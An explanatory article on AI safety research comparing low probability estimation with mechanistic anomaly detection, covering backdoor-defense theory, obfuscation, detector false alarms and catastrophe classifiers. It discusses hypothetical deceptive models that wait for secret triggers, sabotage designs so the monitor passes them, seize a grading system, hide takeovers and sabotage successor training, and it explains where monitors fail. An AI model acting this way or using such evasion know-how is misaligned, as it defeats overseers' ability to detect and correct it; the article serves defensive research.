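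1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses an input distribution $D$ and an original function $f$ from $\mathcal{F}$.
2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ by drawing it from $D$.
3. The attacker sees the trigger and chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from $\mathcal{F}$. It must give a different answer from $f$ on $x^*$, but may differ from $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs drawn from $D$.
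4. A coin flip determines whether the defender receives $f$ with a fresh random input or $f^*$ with the trigger. The defender must accept the first and reject the second.

The defender gets the function's full description and can draw as many random inputs from $D$ as needed, with the function's answers. If the attacker fails to find a valid $f^*$, the defender wins whenever the coin selects the backdoored case. The class $\mathcal{F}$ is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1 - \delta$ if some strategy wins with at least that probability against every attacker. (This $\varepsilon$ is unrelated to the one in ARC's test for unusual reasons.)

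A defender who knew the original function's answer on the input could compare it with the answer given by the function they received. But the defender does not have the original function, so they must recover its answer another way.

### VC dimension

How well the defender can do depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The standard measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way.

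Suppose every function in the class approves beams thicker than some threshold. A single beam can get either label, depending on the threshold. But no threshold approves a 10 mm beam and rejects a 20 mm one, so no set of two beams can get all four combinations of labels, and the VC dimension is 1. To change the trigger's label, the attacker has to move the threshold past it, which also changes the label of every beam in between. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1%, the attacker can do this only when the trigger is among the 0.1% of beams just above the threshold or the 0.1% just below it. The attacker therefore has no valid backdoor for about 99.8% of triggers.

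Suppose the class contains every possible labeling of 1,000 equally likely inputs, so its VC dimension is 1,000. The attacker picks a labeling at random and changes only the trigger's label, which affects 0.1% of inputs. The result is another random labeling, so the defender can't do better than guessing.

Christiano and colleagues proved that this pattern holds in general. If the defender has unlimited computing time, the highest achievable confidence is

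$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor" as the VC dimension grows. The defender can win almost every time if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})$, and not otherwise.

The winning strategy is to relearn the function from examples and take a vote:

1. Draw about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs and label them with the function received.
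2. Use a learning algorithm to predict the answer on the suspicious input from these examples alone.
3. Repeat this with many fresh batches, and reject if most of the predictions disagree with the function's actual answer.

The batches must be small enough that most contain no input on which $f$ and $f^*$ differ, but large enough for the predictions to be accurate. With a VC dimension of 10 and an $\varepsilon$ of 1 in 100,000, each batch has about 20,000 inputs. At least 80% of batches will contain no altered label, and the paper's argument gives the defender at least about a 99.8% chance of winning.

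### Defenders with limited time

The learning algorithm in this proof takes exponential time, so it would be useless for a large model. Christiano and colleagues therefore also considered defenders that run in time polynomial in the length of the input and in $1/\delta$. They call a class efficiently defendable if such a defender can win with confidence $1 - \delta$ whenever $\varepsilon$ is small enough.

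Relearning still works if the class is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm can use random examples to find a function that is very likely to be right on nearly all inputs. Every such class is efficiently defendable.

A class of functions can be defendable against backdoors without being efficiently learnable, at least in an idealized setting where programs can consult a shared random function. One example is a class of $2^n$ random-looking functions that no efficient algorithm can learn from examples. Any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid backdoor. Christiano and colleagues also extend the class so that the attacker can change the answer on one chosen input. The defender can still detect that input, because the function's description lists it.

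Decision trees are a more natural example. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input's bits and gives its answer when it reaches a leaf. When every input is equally likely, a leaf that is $k$ questions deep receives 1 in $2^k$ inputs. Suppose the trigger reaches depth $k$ in the original tree and depth $k^*$ in the backdoored one. The two trees disagree on every input that reaches both of those leaves, which is at least $2^{-(k+k^*)}$ of all inputs. Since they may disagree on at most $\varepsilon$ of inputs,

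$$k + k^* \ge \log_2(1/\varepsilon).$$

For example, suppose the trees have up to 1,000 leaves and $\varepsilon$ is $2^{-60}$, so that the two depths add up to at least 60. A random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a leaf 30 or more questions deep. The trigger is also random, so it almost certainly reaches a leaf less than 30 deep in the original tree, and must then reach one more than 30 deep in the backdoored tree. The defender can therefore reject any input that reaches depth 30. This takes no longer than evaluating the tree once, so it is much faster than any learning algorithm could be.

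Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defense because it examines how the function reached its answer and doesn't run the function on any other inputs. In *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, mechanistic defenses play the role that heuristic explanations would play for a neural network.

Simple mechanistic checks can fail, though. For a formula made of AND and OR gates, one might check whether any gate receives an unusual pattern of inputs. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula that defeats this check. The formula gives the same answer as "$x_n$ AND $x_{n-1}$", except when the last bit is 0 and all the others are 1. Each gate receives every possible pattern on at least one in eight random inputs, so no gate receives an unusual pattern when the backdoor is triggered. Rewriting the formula exposes the backdoor, because the new version has a part that is true only when the first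 $n-1$ bits are all 1.

A detector that examined a network's activations one at a time could have the same weakness. People can also optimize a model to keep its activations looking normal.

### When obfuscation wins

Logic circuits in general are much harder to defend than decision trees. Christiano and colleagues proved that the class of polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable, assuming that two cryptographic tools exist, one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscators. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites a program without changing its behavior, so that no efficient observer can tell which of two equivalent programs the result came from.

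The attacker first obfuscates a function that uses a secret key to assign each input a random-looking bit. After the trigger is drawn at random, the attacker makes a "punctured" key, which gives the right bit for every other input but reveals nothing about the trigger's bit. The backdoored program uses this key on every input except the trigger, where it uses a stored value to return the wrong bit. The attacker then obfuscates this program too.

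Suppose the defender receives a program and an input on which it returns 1, and must decide whether 1 is the right bit. Obfuscation hides whether the program contains the full key or a punctured key and a stored value. Even if the defender knew the key was punctured, it wouldn't help them find the right bit. An efficient defender can therefore do only negligibly better than guessing.

In this case, the defender has enough information to detect the trigger. Polynomial-size circuits have polynomial VC dimension and the backdoor changes only one of $2^n$ inputs, so by the earlier theorem a defender with unlimited time would almost always win. But detection can still take too much computation, even when the defender is given the trigger.

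It isn't known which classes of functions between decision trees and general circuits can be defended efficiently. Christiano and colleagues leave the question open for circuits of logarithmic depth, which cryptographic assumptions suggest can't be learned efficiently.

### Who chooses the trigger?

All of the positive results depend on the trigger being random and on the attacker choosing $f$ before seeing it. Without this assumption, the original and backdoored functions could swap roles. For example, suppose each function in the class returns 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose an original function that returns 1 on it and a backdoored function that returns 1 on some other random input. Whether the defender received the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, the function would almost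 always return 0 on that input. The defender could only guess which case it was in, even though the class has a VC dimension of 1.

A deceptive model's trigger wouldn't be random. For example, the model could wait for the factors of RSA-2048, which are fixed, and the theorems don't guarantee that a defender would catch it. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in the analogy between backdoors and deceptive alignment.

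The flaw matters most for defenses based on relearning. If ordinary training produced a deceptive model, training a new model on its answers might produce another. The new model would match the old one on every example and could still turn harmful on the same signal, so a vote among several such models might still select the harmful output. Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about mechanistic defenses, which could look for the part of the network that detects whether the model is in training, but they had few examples of such defenses and none for neural networks.

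### Watching the training

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce the obfuscated program in the proof. Christiano and colleagues think it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in a looser sense, since researchers already find networks very hard to reverse engineer. But developers, unlike the defender in the game, have a record of how the model was trained. In the cryptographic construction, a defender with the original key could compute the right bit for the trigger and see that the program's answer was wrong. A training record might similarly help developers understand a network whose final weights are unreadable.

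This is the idea behind ARC's plan to record structure as it forms during training and pass it to the estimator. In ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Winer argues that analyzing finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case, because most cryptographers believe that obfuscation this strong is possible.

Suppose the engineering assistant discovers during training that a certain coolant destroys the ozone layer, a fact no human knows. If it later recommended the coolant to cause harm, developers who had only the finished model might see nothing wrong. Under ARC's plan, the estimator would have gained the same fact when the assistant learned it, so its estimate of the probability of catastrophe should account for the danger. Winer thinks it is probably infeasible to extract all such facts from the finished weights, but likely feasible to extract them during training.

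One could object that this amounts to training a second model and assuming it is honest. Winer calls this description "very loosely correct". The second model would be built for estimation and wouldn't be competitive as a product, so developers would probably use it to align the ordinary network, which they would then deploy.

The comparison with the secret key also makes the task look easier than it is. The key is a single short string that lets the defender answer their question directly, while ARC would have to extract structure from a huge number of small weight changes. Winer's example is AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without a training set. The rules of its games, its learning algorithm and a random seed are in principle enough to reproduce the network. But running that short program repeats the training, so ARC would also need longer descriptions that take less time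 to use.

The plan also requires access to the training run. A company that downloads someone else's finished model has only the weights, and a backdoor that an attacker inserts after training would not appear in the original developer's records.

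## Which failures does each method cover?

An anomaly detector can flag a trigger that no advance estimate could have accounted for. But a model can also produce a catastrophic output through its usual internal processes, in which case the detector may not flag it. The two methods also require different things from developers and fail in different ways.

| | Low probability estimation | Mechanistic anomaly detection |
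|---|---|---|
| What developers must supply | The model, an input distribution $D$ and a catastrophe detector $C$ | The model's internals and a trusted set |
| When it acts | Before deployment, and again whenever the model or $D$ changes | On each request during deployment |
| What it outputs | One probability for the whole of $D$ | A flag or a pass for one request |
| Cost per use | None, after one large calculation | From under 0.1% extra time to 12 seconds or more, plus the time people spend on flagged cases |
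| What makes it fail silently | $D$ leaves out the trigger, $C$ passes the bad output, or the estimator finds no failing input or overlooks a correlation | The bad mechanism was already active in the trusted set, or barely changes what the detector measures |

Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safe, so the error can go unnoticed. For example, when importance sampling finds no failing input, it returns zero, as it would for a perfectly safe model. An overestimate can waste auditors' time, as Parulekar and Liu note, but somebody will look into it.

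Wrongly assuming independence can be just as misleading, as a commenter on ARC's tail-risk post warned. Suppose a model acts catastrophically only when three internal checks all indicate that it is in real use. Each check succeeds on the same one input in 10 million because all three respond to the same clue. The true rate is $10^{-7}$, but an estimator that treated the checks as independent would return $10^{-21}$.

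A detector fails silently when it passes a bad case. False alarms are easy to notice, but they can also lead to silent failures if operators get tired of them and raise the threshold.

### A rare accident within D

Suppose the engineering assistant designs a dangerously weak dam whenever a project description combines a certain soil, a very tall wall and an obscure unit of measurement. Each is fairly common in $D$, but only one description in 10 million has all three. $C$ correctly classifies the design as catastrophic.

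Estimation should catch this failure. The failure has a definite probability under $D$, and an estimator might estimate that probability from the three contributing factors without a sample in which they all occur together, as in ARC's example of three independent conditions.

Anomaly detection is less dependable here because all three ingredients would probably appear in the trusted set, and the assistant may be getting a bad result from its usual method. A detector might still flag the case if the combination pushed the activations far outside their normal range.

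Some deliberate failures also belong in this category. A deceptive model could use some arbitrary detail of each request to choose when to act catastrophically, doing so on about one request in 10 million without needing to recognize deployment. ARC points out that a model typically spends much more time deployed than in training, so a low constant rate could produce no catastrophe during training but eventually lead to one in deployment. Estimation suits this case because the model chooses requests the same way on $D$ as it does in real use.

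### A trigger outside D

If the trigger can't occur in $D$, a perfect estimator returns zero, which is correct for $D$ and useless for deployment. *Where did D go?*, a critique of ARC's estimation work, describes three ways in which an attacker could exploit a difference between testing and deployment:

- The test platform's sensors give readings with three significant figures and the deployed ones give four.
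- Testers mostly have fast connections to a nearby data center, while real users are all over the world.
- The attacker sends a secret signal that the testers have never heard of.

Connection speed is the easiest to deal with, because slow connections appear in $D$. If they make up one test request in 10,000 but a third of real ones, a failure they trigger will happen about 3,300 times as often as estimated. Developers who learn about the difference can correct $D$ and rerun the estimate, but they can't do this for a signal they don't know about.

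ARC suggests widening $D$ by adding noise to the training inputs. In the limit, $D$ becomes a uniform distribution over all inputs, which includes any catastrophic ones. But most of these inputs would be gibberish, and a random string of 50 letters has less than a 1 in $10^{70}$ chance of matching a particular 50-letter trigger. ARC thinks making a model safer on random inputs might still help in practice, but doesn't expect these measures to reveal every deceptive model.

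*Where did D go?* also objects that all of ARC's results so far assume a distribution fixed in advance. ARC notes that adding a generative model in front of the network can turn random bits into realistic inputs. This makes the mathematics more general, but someone would still need to know the deployment distribution to build a generator that matches it.

Anomaly detection should catch triggers outside $D$, for the same reason that it could catch the factors of RSA-2048.

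Mechanistic anomaly detection could still fail in the sensor example. Every deployed reading has a fourth digit, so a sensitive detector might flag every request on the first day. The operators would probably decide that the extra digit was harmless and add some of these requests to the trusted set. If the model used the digit to detect that testing was over but did not act on this until a month later, the detector would by then treat the model's internal representation of being deployed as normal.

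*Where did D go?* suggests another way to use an explanation of the model. A good enough explanation might reveal a dangerous mechanism in the network even if nobody has an input that activates it, and developers could then edit the weights to remove it. Some software reviewers similarly reject a line of code that deletes every file even if the program can never reach it, because a later change might make it reachable. Removing the mechanism would deal with triggers that neither $D$ nor the trusted set contains, but nobody has an explanation this good for a large model.

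### A bad output that C passes

Suppose the assistant proposes a bridge cable with a coating that fails after ten years, but $C$ simulates only the first five. Estimation counts an output as a failure only if $C$ returns 1, so even a perfect estimate could leave out every collapse caused by the coating.

But estimation can be useful even if $C$ rarely recognizes these outputs. ARC suggests that even a skilled thief might fail to fool the cameras one time in a trillion, and that developers could train the system to make this detectable tampering rarer. If a deceptive assistant sabotages one design in 10 million, and $C$ recognizes one sabotaged design in a million, the estimate should be $10^{-13}$. An honest assistant's estimate should be far lower.

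The comparison breaks down if $C$ also reports catastrophes for harmless designs. If it does this for one harmless design in 10 billion, both assistants will get an estimate of about $10^{-10}$, and the sabotage will change that estimate by only one part in 1,000. The comparison also fails if $C$ always misses some catastrophes and the model can distinguish them from the rest.

Anomaly detection should catch the sabotaged cable. $C$ normally passes a design because the design is safe, but it passes this one because the assistant worked out what $C$ would overlook. ARC's plan for repairing $C$ depends on detecting that difference. The plan assumes that $C$ is robust enough that the assistant can fool it only by deliberately thinking about how.

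Neither method would catch an honest mistake that $C$ shares. Suppose the assistant recommends an insulation whose fibers cause cancer decades later, as asbestos did, and nobody has discovered this yet. The assistant chose it and $C$ passed it for the usual reasons.

### A defection for the usual reasons

A model may also turn against its operators without any change in how it makes decisions. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano argues that no conceptually surprising change is needed to get from a model that seeks reward by trying to hack into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to one that would try to take over the US government. The same behavior just has to scale up as models get smarter.

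Suppose the engineering assistant has always chosen whichever action its graders would score highest. A project then gives it access to the grading system, and the highest-scoring action is to seize control of that system. A detector that compares mechanisms may find that the same mechanism produced this action and the earlier ones.

Estimation is better suited to catching this, because it doesn't depend on the reason being unusual. If $D$ includes projects with this kind of access and $C$ recognizes the takeover, a good explanation of how the assistant chooses its actions should lead to a high estimate.

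This failure can easily combine with the previous one. Christiano expects that penalizing bad behavior could produce models that still seek reward but try harder to avoid the penalty, which gives them a motive to stop people from noticing a takeover. Such a model would prefer a takeover that $C$ does not flag.

Estimation covers a failure only if the trigger is in $D$ and $C$ recognizes the output. Anomaly detection covers it only if the mechanism is unusual. A failure can therefore escape both methods if its mechanism is normal and either its trigger is outside $D$ or $C$ doesn't recognize its output.

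### A billion uses with both methods

Suppose an operator expects $N$ uses, the model fails at rate $p$, and the detector has a detection rate $r$ and a false alarm rate $f$. When failures are rare,

$$\text{missed failures} = Np(1-r), \qquad \text{false alarms} \approx Nf.$$

A model used a billion times with a failure rate of 1 in 10 million will fail about 100 times. A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 0.1% false alarm rate misses about 10 of those failures and raises about a million false alarms, so only about one flag in 11,000 marks a real failure.

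Reducing the false alarms to 1,000 would require a false alarm rate of $1{,}000/10^9$, or one in a million. About one flag in 12 would then be real, and one person could review the false alarms in about a month at ten minutes each. Few detectors come close to this false alarm rate. Under the Gaussian model used earlier for benchmark scores, reaching it while keeping the 90% detection rate would require an AUROC of about 0.99999.

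The next table shows what happens if developers lower the failure rate before deployment.

| Failure rate | Failures in a billion uses | Missed at 90% detection | False alarms at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 10 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 | 0.1 | 1,000,000 |

Making failures ten times rarer prevents as much harm as adding the detector, without the million false alarms. If the detector is also used, making failures rarer doesn't reduce its false alarms, because they come from harmless requests.

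It does let the operator use a higher threshold. With only 10 failures expected, a detector that catches half of them will miss 5. Under the same Gaussian model, raising this detector's threshold until it catches half the failures would cut false alarms from a million to about 6,000.

An estimate doesn't lower the failure rate by itself. Developers have to train the model against the estimate, restrict the model's use, or decide not to release it. In *Low Probability Estimation*, Matolcsi warns that training against an unreliable estimate could be dangerous, because the training may exploit the estimator's errors. The estimate might then fall from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million while the actual failure rate stayed at 1 in 10 million.

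### When the two reductions multiply

The second row of the table assumes that the detector catches 90% of the failures that remain after training, which may not be true. Suppose 90 of the original 100 failures are easy to flag and the detector catches all of them, while the other 10 are hard and it catches none, so its detection rate is 90%. If training removes nine-tenths of each kind, 9 easy failures and 1 hard one remain, and the detector misses 1. But if training removes only the 90 easy ones, the detector misses all 10 that remain, and the operator would have done just as well with training alone.

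Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that if ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time, independently of one another, they all fail together one time in 10 billion. If they always fail in the same conditions, the chance that all ten fail is still 10%. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for aligning a model and tentatively concluded that they share many weaknesses. They left out monitoring and safety evaluations, but considered them promising additions because they differ so much from those seven.

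They also argue that a less reliable technique can be more useful than a reliable one if it fails in different conditions. In the example above, the detector with the 90% detection rate misses all 10 hard failures, while a detector that caught a random half of all failures would miss 5 of them.

Training and detection are most likely to overlap if developers use the same signal for both. If they train the model until a particular detector stops flagging it, and then deploy it with that detector, the remaining failures will be the ones the detector misses.

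ARC's ideal versions of the two methods might overlap less in the failures they cover, even though both rely on an explanation of the model. If the explanation left out a rare harmful mechanism, the estimate would be too low, but a detector would be more likely to flag an output from that mechanism because the explanation couldn't account for it.

### When a flag comes too late

A flag prevents a failure only if there is something safe to do instead and enough time to do it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case with both. In 2016 a student pilot passed out during a high-speed turn, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected that the plane was about to crash, leveled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The paper also gives the example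 of a car that is two feet from a wall and traveling at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't crashed yet but which no controller can stop in time.

*Certified Control* (2021) describes a common design that takes this into account. Engineers identify a recovery region, the set of states from which a simple, well-tested backup controller can always keep the system safe. The backup has to take over before the system leaves this region.

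For most requests, the engineering assistant is well inside its recovery region, because it can decline to answer and the customer can hire an engineer. But if the assistant is running a chemical reactor that needs constant adjustment and nothing else can run it, stopping the assistant could cause an accident.

A flag can also come too late when the damage builds up over many steps. One risk described in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* is that a model sabotages the training of a newer model, which might then stage a coup. If the detector flags the old model only after developers have released the new one, shutting down the old one won't help.

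False alarms are dangerous when stopping is dangerous. Suppose this is true of 1% of the billion uses, or 10 million. At a failure rate of 1 in 10 million, about one of these uses will fail. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector will interrupt about 10,000 harmless ones. If one interruption in 10,000 led to a disaster, the detector would cause about as many disasters as it could prevent.

In these situations, the only real protection is a low failure rate before deployment. Developers should estimate this rate separately for the high-stakes uses, because an average over all requests could hide a much higher rate in that 1%. For comparison, commercial aviation regulators call a failure "extremely improbable" at a probability of $10^{-9}$, or about one failure in a billion flight hours, according to Hobbs and colleagues. They also say that their run-time systems are meant to add to confidence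 in the main controller, not replace it.

### When review and retraining are enough

If the assistant can safely decline to answer, a flag can prevent later failures as well as the current one. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Christiano proposes shutting the system down after the detector flags a betrayal, then retraining it on the case that revealed the problem.

Retraining after the detector catches a failure can be very effective if many failures have the same cause. Suppose all 100 failures come from one trigger, and the detector has an independent 90% chance of flagging each. On average, it will miss about 0.11 failures before its first catch. If retraining then removes the trigger's effect, the rest never happen. If the 100 failures had unrelated causes, retraining after each catch wouldn't prevent the others, and the detector would miss 10 on average. If there is one cause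 but the detector can't recognize it, all 100 failures will occur.

Developers also need time to act after catching a failure. Angell and colleagues consider a model that answers a million requests a day. At that pace, a billion uses take nearly three years and the model fails about once every ten days. Ten days might be long enough to retrain it. If the false alarm rate were 0.1%, reviewers would have to find the real flag among 1,000 false alarms a day, but a rate of one in a million would produce only one a day. Retraining after catching the first failure would be too slow if the trigger appeared in the news, because it could then reach thousands of copies of the model within minutes.

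Reviewers must also be able to see what is wrong. Christiano writes in *Returning to ARC* that even optimists expect monitoring to break down once people can't recognize malicious behavior when someone points it out. He thinks this is likely to affect many monitoring methods at about the same time. For now, review and retraining are best suited to mistakes an operator can tolerate. Johnston and colleagues likewise think current detectors may be useful in low-stakes applications but need improvement before they are used in high-stakes ones.

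### Could a cheap classifier do both jobs?

A simpler alternative is to run a lightweight classifier on every output and block whatever looks harmful. This doesn't require an estimate of $p$ or an account of the model's mechanisms, and some companies already do it. Anthropic's first version of such a system increased compute use by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced the share of flagged traffic to 0.05% in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They screen every exchange with a linear probe on the model's activations, which adds almost no compute, and send only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar system that sends uncertain cases, those scoring between two thresholds, to a larger language model.

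A classifier like this has much the same false alarm problem as an anomaly detector. If it flags 0.05% of a billion requests, that makes 500,000 flags, nearly all of them false if only 100 requests are catastrophic. The false alarm rate also depends on what people ask. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports false alarms on 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one standard test and 26% of those in a harder one. If 1% of the assistant's billion requests were like the harder questions, those requests would produce 2.6 million false alarms. Larger classifiers generally did better on these questions.

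A commenter on ARC's tail-risk post argued that estimation is either difficult or mostly unnecessary, depending on $C$. If $C$ is a weaker model that investigates each output at length, as ARC hopes, an estimator has to analyze all of $C$'s written reasoning as well as the main model. If $C$ is a single quick pass through a weak model, developers can run it on every output, which would solve most of the problems estimation is meant to solve.

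An ARC researcher replied that monitoring can't produce a model that developers believe is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Monitoring lets developers retrain the model after catching a problem, but they may have no safe action to fall back on in the meantime. The commenter accepted this and agreed that suppressing catastrophes in advance would be valuable when there is no time to retrain.

The other half of the dilemma is harder to answer. A 100-layer network that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning runs the equivalent of a million layers in sequence, and it picks a specific token after every hundred layers. The commenter doubted that an estimator could show that such reasoning always reaches the right conclusion, especially if the reasoning considers some warning signs along the way. The ARC researcher thought the extra difficulty was probably not that bad, because handling a single pass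 would already require most of the same abilities. Little evidence supports this so far, and cumulant propagation's advantage over sampling shrinks as networks get deeper.

The commenter also pointed out that training against an estimate needs a robust $C$, just as training against a monitor needs a robust monitor. The ARC researcher agreed, but thought $C$ would need only a one-in-a-million chance of catching any particular catastrophe. A monitor with that detection rate would be worthless, so estimation has an advantage here if someone can build a sufficiently accurate estimator.

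The objection is strongest for catastrophes that are easy to recognize from the output. A fast classifier could catch the weak dam, an obviously harmful response to a trigger outside $D$, and an open attempt to take over the grading system, whatever mechanism produced them. It would be worse than a slow $C$ at catching the sabotaged bridge cable, and anomaly detection can help most in that case.

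Operators could also use the fast classifier to choose which outputs to check with $C$. If $C$ takes 1,000 times as long to run as the model, checking every output would multiply the total computation by about 1,000, while checking only the most suspicious 0.1% would double it. As with two-stage anomaly detection, though, outputs passed by the first stage would never be checked with $C$.

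## Can each method improve the other?

An estimate of $p$ covers only the catastrophes that $C$ recognizes, so its usefulness depends on how good $C$ is. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes ARC's plan to use anomaly detection to improve $C$. Developers could also use estimation to find out how many catastrophes an anomaly detector would miss.

### Repairing the catastrophe detector

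ARC wants $C$ to have a reasonable chance of catching any catastrophe, but also wants developers to be able to build a useful model that almost never triggers $C$. These aims conflict. ARC's default $C$, a weaker but trusted AI system, could run its own experiments on a proposed action and treat any part it didn't understand as potentially catastrophic. This would catch more sabotage but also count a lot of good engineering as catastrophic.

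ARC's plan is to distinguish actions that look harmless to $C$ because they are harmless from actions that $M$ carefully selected to look harmless. ARC describes the plan only roughly, but the simplest version would treat $M$ and $C$ as one system and fit an anomaly detector $A$ to it, using a trusted set of harmless actions that $C$ passed. The repaired catastrophe detector would return 1 if $C$ returned 1, or if $A$ detected that $C$ had passed the action for an unusual reason.

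To see how this changes the estimate, let $b$ be the share of outputs that are harmful and $c$ the share of those that $C$ recognizes. Let $a$ be the share of the remaining harmful outputs that $A$ flags, and $f$ its false alarm rate. If $C$ itself has no false alarms, then

$$p_{\text{repaired}} \approx b\,[c + (1-c)\,a] + f.$$

The deceptive assistant from the earlier example sabotages one design in 10 million, and $C$ recognizes only one sabotaged design in a million. With $C$ alone, the estimate is $10^{-13}$. If $A$ flags 90% of the sabotaged designs, the flagged designs add about $9 \times 10^{-8}$ to the estimate, which is 900,000 times as much. But $A$'s false alarms also add to the estimate, and an honest assistant would cause them too.

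| False alarm rate of $A$ | Estimate for an honest assistant | Estimate for the deceptive assistant | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $10^{-3}$ | $1.00009 \times 10^{-3}$ | 1.00009 |
| 1 in a million | $10^{-6}$ | $1.09 \times 10^{-6}$ | 1.09 |
| 1 in 100 million | $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-7}$ | 10 |

The repair therefore helps only if false alarms are rarer than the sabotage, which is a stricter requirement than most operators would have. A reviewer can work with a detector that raises one false alarm per million requests, but here such a detector would barely distinguish the two assistants.

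Because $C$ runs only during development, these false alarms would harm training rather than interrupt customers. If developers trained the model until the repaired detector almost never returned 1, the model would learn to avoid anything that $A$ treated as new, including a creative way of protecting the diamond. Developers could investigate the false alarms and add the harmless mechanisms to the trusted set, but this would take the same kind of work as reviewing flags in deployment.

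The estimator would have to analyze $A$ as well as $M$ and $C$. This might be feasible for a Mahalanobis detector, which only multiplies the activations by a matrix, adds up some squares and applies a threshold. Wu and colleagues point out that their method can handle a simple function of a network's output by treating it as one more activation function. Analyzing the influence-based detector would be much harder, because it repeatedly changes the model's weights and reruns the model.

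ARC has not developed the plan much further. It thought it was more likely to fail at estimating the probability of a catastrophe than at defining catastrophe in a way that would make the estimate worthwhile, so it gave the definition lower priority.

### Catastrophes that the detector misses

An operator who uses an anomaly detector cares most about the catastrophes that get past it. Their probability is

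$$q = \Pr_{x \sim D}[C(M(x)) = 1 \text{ and } A(x) = 0] = p\,(1 - r),$$

where $r$ is the detector's detection rate on the catastrophes in $D$. Nobody seems to have proposed estimating $q$, but the idea follows directly from the definitions of $C$ and $A$. The closest published suggestion is ARC's idea of estimating and minimizing the probability of *detectable* tampering, which concerns attempts that get caught.

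Estimating both $p$ and $q$ would give the detection rate, since $r = 1 - q/p$. Benchmarks can measure this rate only on planted failures, while $q$ concerns the failures this particular model would produce.

For example, suppose that a model's activations are Gaussian with independent features, and that it behaves catastrophically whenever one feature is more than 5.2 standard deviations above its mean. This happens on about 1 input in 10 million. The operator uses a Mahalanobis detector with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. With 10 features, the detector flags about 99.5% of the failures, so $q$ is about $5 \times 10^{-10}$. With 4,096 features, ordinary variation in the other features hides the extreme one, so the detector flags only about 0.3% of the failures and $q$ is almost as large as $p$.

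Developers could calculate both results without finding a failing input, and would learn that the second detector was useless before relying on it. But the calculation and the detector both assume Gaussian activations. If that assumption is wrong, the detector could miss failures that the calculation predicts it will catch.

Estimating $q$ would also help developers choose a threshold by showing how many real failures they would miss if they raised it. They usually can't measure this otherwise, though they can measure the false alarm rate by ordinary sampling, because false alarms are common enough to count.

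It would also show whether training and detection overlap. In the earlier example, 90 of 100 failures are easy to flag and 10 are hard, and training removes only the easy ones. This lowers $p$ from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-8}$ but leaves $q$ at $10^{-8}$, because the detector would have caught all the failures that training removed.

$q$ is harder to estimate than $p$ because it is even smaller. If the detector catches 99.9% of catastrophes, $q$ is a thousand times smaller than $p$, and measuring it by sampling would take a thousand times as many runs. An estimator must also account for how $C$ and $A$ are related. One that treated them as independent would estimate that a detector with a 0.1% false alarm rate catches only 0.1% of catastrophes, however good the detector was.

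An estimate of $q$ also leaves out any catastrophe that $C$ doesn't recognize or that $D$ doesn't include. Using the same anomaly detector, $A$, to repair $C$ wouldn't help, because the repair adds only cases that $A$ flags and $q$ counts only cases that $A$ passes. Developers would need to repair $C$ with a different detector from the one they deploy.

### One estimator for several tasks

ARC's versions of the two methods are more closely connected, because both would use the same heuristic estimator $G$. Christiano and colleagues illustrate how $G$ should work by having it estimate the sum of 20 digits, which are the sixth digits after the decimal point of $\sqrt{101}$, $\sqrt{102}$, and so on up to $\sqrt{120}$. With no further information, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so $G$ should estimate $20 \times 4.5 = 90$. Given a proof that the first digit is 5, it should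 change its estimate to $5 + 19 \times 4.5 = 90.5$. Given proofs for all 20 digits, it should return the correct sum, 78.

For a neural network, the set of arguments $\Pi$ would describe how the network works. Low probability estimation then asks for

$$G\big(\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[C(M(x))] \mid \Pi\big),$$

where $\Pi$ explains the behavior of both $M$ and $C$. Anomaly detection uses arguments that explain the model's low average loss, and asks whether they also predict a low loss on one new input $x^*$. Christiano and colleagues add a formula that combines features of both:

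$$G\big(C(M(x^*)) \mid \Pi,\ \text{trace of } M \text{ on } x^*\big).$$

The trace is a record of the model's internal computations on $x^*$. This formula estimates the chance that $C$ would classify one particular output as catastrophic, without running $C$. It is most useful when $C$ is too slow to run on every output.

This would be a run-time monitor built from estimation tools. It could catch the model triggered by the factors of RSA-2048, because the trace would show that the model had detected them. It also wouldn't need to flag a harmless rescue by nanobots, since $C$ wouldn't classify that as a catastrophe. But it would miss any catastrophe that $C$ misses, such as the sabotaged bridge cable, which an anomaly detector should flag.

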